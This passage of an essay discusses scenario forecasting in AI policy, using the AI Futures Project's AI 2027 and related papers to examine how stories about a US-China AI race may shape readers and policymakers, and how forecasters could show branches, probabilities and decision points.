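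A randomised survey could test how ordinary readers respond. Researchers could give one group the race ending, a second group the slowdown ending and a third an unrelated story. They would ask everyone whether they supported a pause, a treaty or a government AGI project, and how likely they thought China was to keep a deal. If the race ending increased support for a pause but reduced trust in China, both the authors and their critics would be partly right. The researchers should repeat the questions a month later, because by then people may remember the rivalry better than the committee's vote.

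The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* also defends writing scenarios as a way to test policies. It asks people with a proposal to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. Many proposals fail this test, and "beat China" is one of the paper's main examples. The paper quotes the writer Gwern, who asks what America would do with a one-year lead. America could hack China's AI projects, ask the United Nations to approve air strikes, sell China access to the technology, or enjoy a year of economic growth. Anyone who can't choose has no clear reason to want the lead. Scenarios used this way can make racing look less attractive.

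Writing a scenario changed the authors' plans too. They wanted America and China to agree to a pause, then realised that much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist yet, so they added an urgent programme to develop it earlier in the story. They could easily have overlooked this problem if they had only argued for a treaty in the abstract.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that scenario forecasting has drawbacks. People tend to think an event is more likely once they can easily imagine it, which psychologists call the simulation heuristic. Someone who spends months describing one future in detail may become too confident that it will happen, and so may people who read the description. Policymakers can also become attached to a single scenario and choose policies that work only if it comes true.

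The authors' example shows how this could happen. They test a law that would make AI companies pay for the harm they cause, using the moment in *AI 2027* when OpenBrain must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. They conclude that the law would do little to help, because China is only two months behind. They are probably right about that scenario. But if everyone tests policies against that moment, they may all reject measures that would work if the US had a seven-month lead, or if the Chinese government didn't want to race. The authors accept that someone might prefer to test a law against another scenario.

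### How to forecast a race without encouraging one

An author who expects a race shouldn't hide it. Governments need to know about a likely disaster to prevent it, and a forecaster who leaves out unwelcome predictions will soon lose readers' trust. But an author can make it much harder to mistake a likely race for an inevitable one.

Including several branches helps, especially if they differ in more than the ending. The Centre for Future Generations published five scenarios with different assumptions about technology and politics, and marked the points where policymakers had to choose. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's most famous work, has only two branches, which separate after China has already stolen Agent-2 and nearly caught up. Neither includes an agreement between the two governments to slow down before either has superintelligence. The project says it wants to write many more branches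 with different starting conditions, and its *AI 2040: Plan A*, published 15 months after *AI 2027*, describes a negotiated slowdown.

Stating probabilities would also help, although it is awkward in a story. The AI Futures Project jokes about writing "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI". A note in the margin could give the figure without interrupting the story, but it would have to be prominent, because readers remember a title better than a footnote. The team did not add a note near the top of the page explaining the year in the title until November 2025, more than seven months after publication. When Kokotajlo told a critical reader that he had never claimed to know the date, the reader replied that 2027 had become his claim to fame.

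The most useful addition to AI 2027 would be to show where people could have acted differently. In the race ending, the president turns down China's offer of a pause in November 2027. AI 2027 could explain who might have persuaded him to accept and what inspections he would have needed, and estimate the chance that he would have agreed, such as 30%. A real adviser could then start preparing the inspections before anyone offers a pause.
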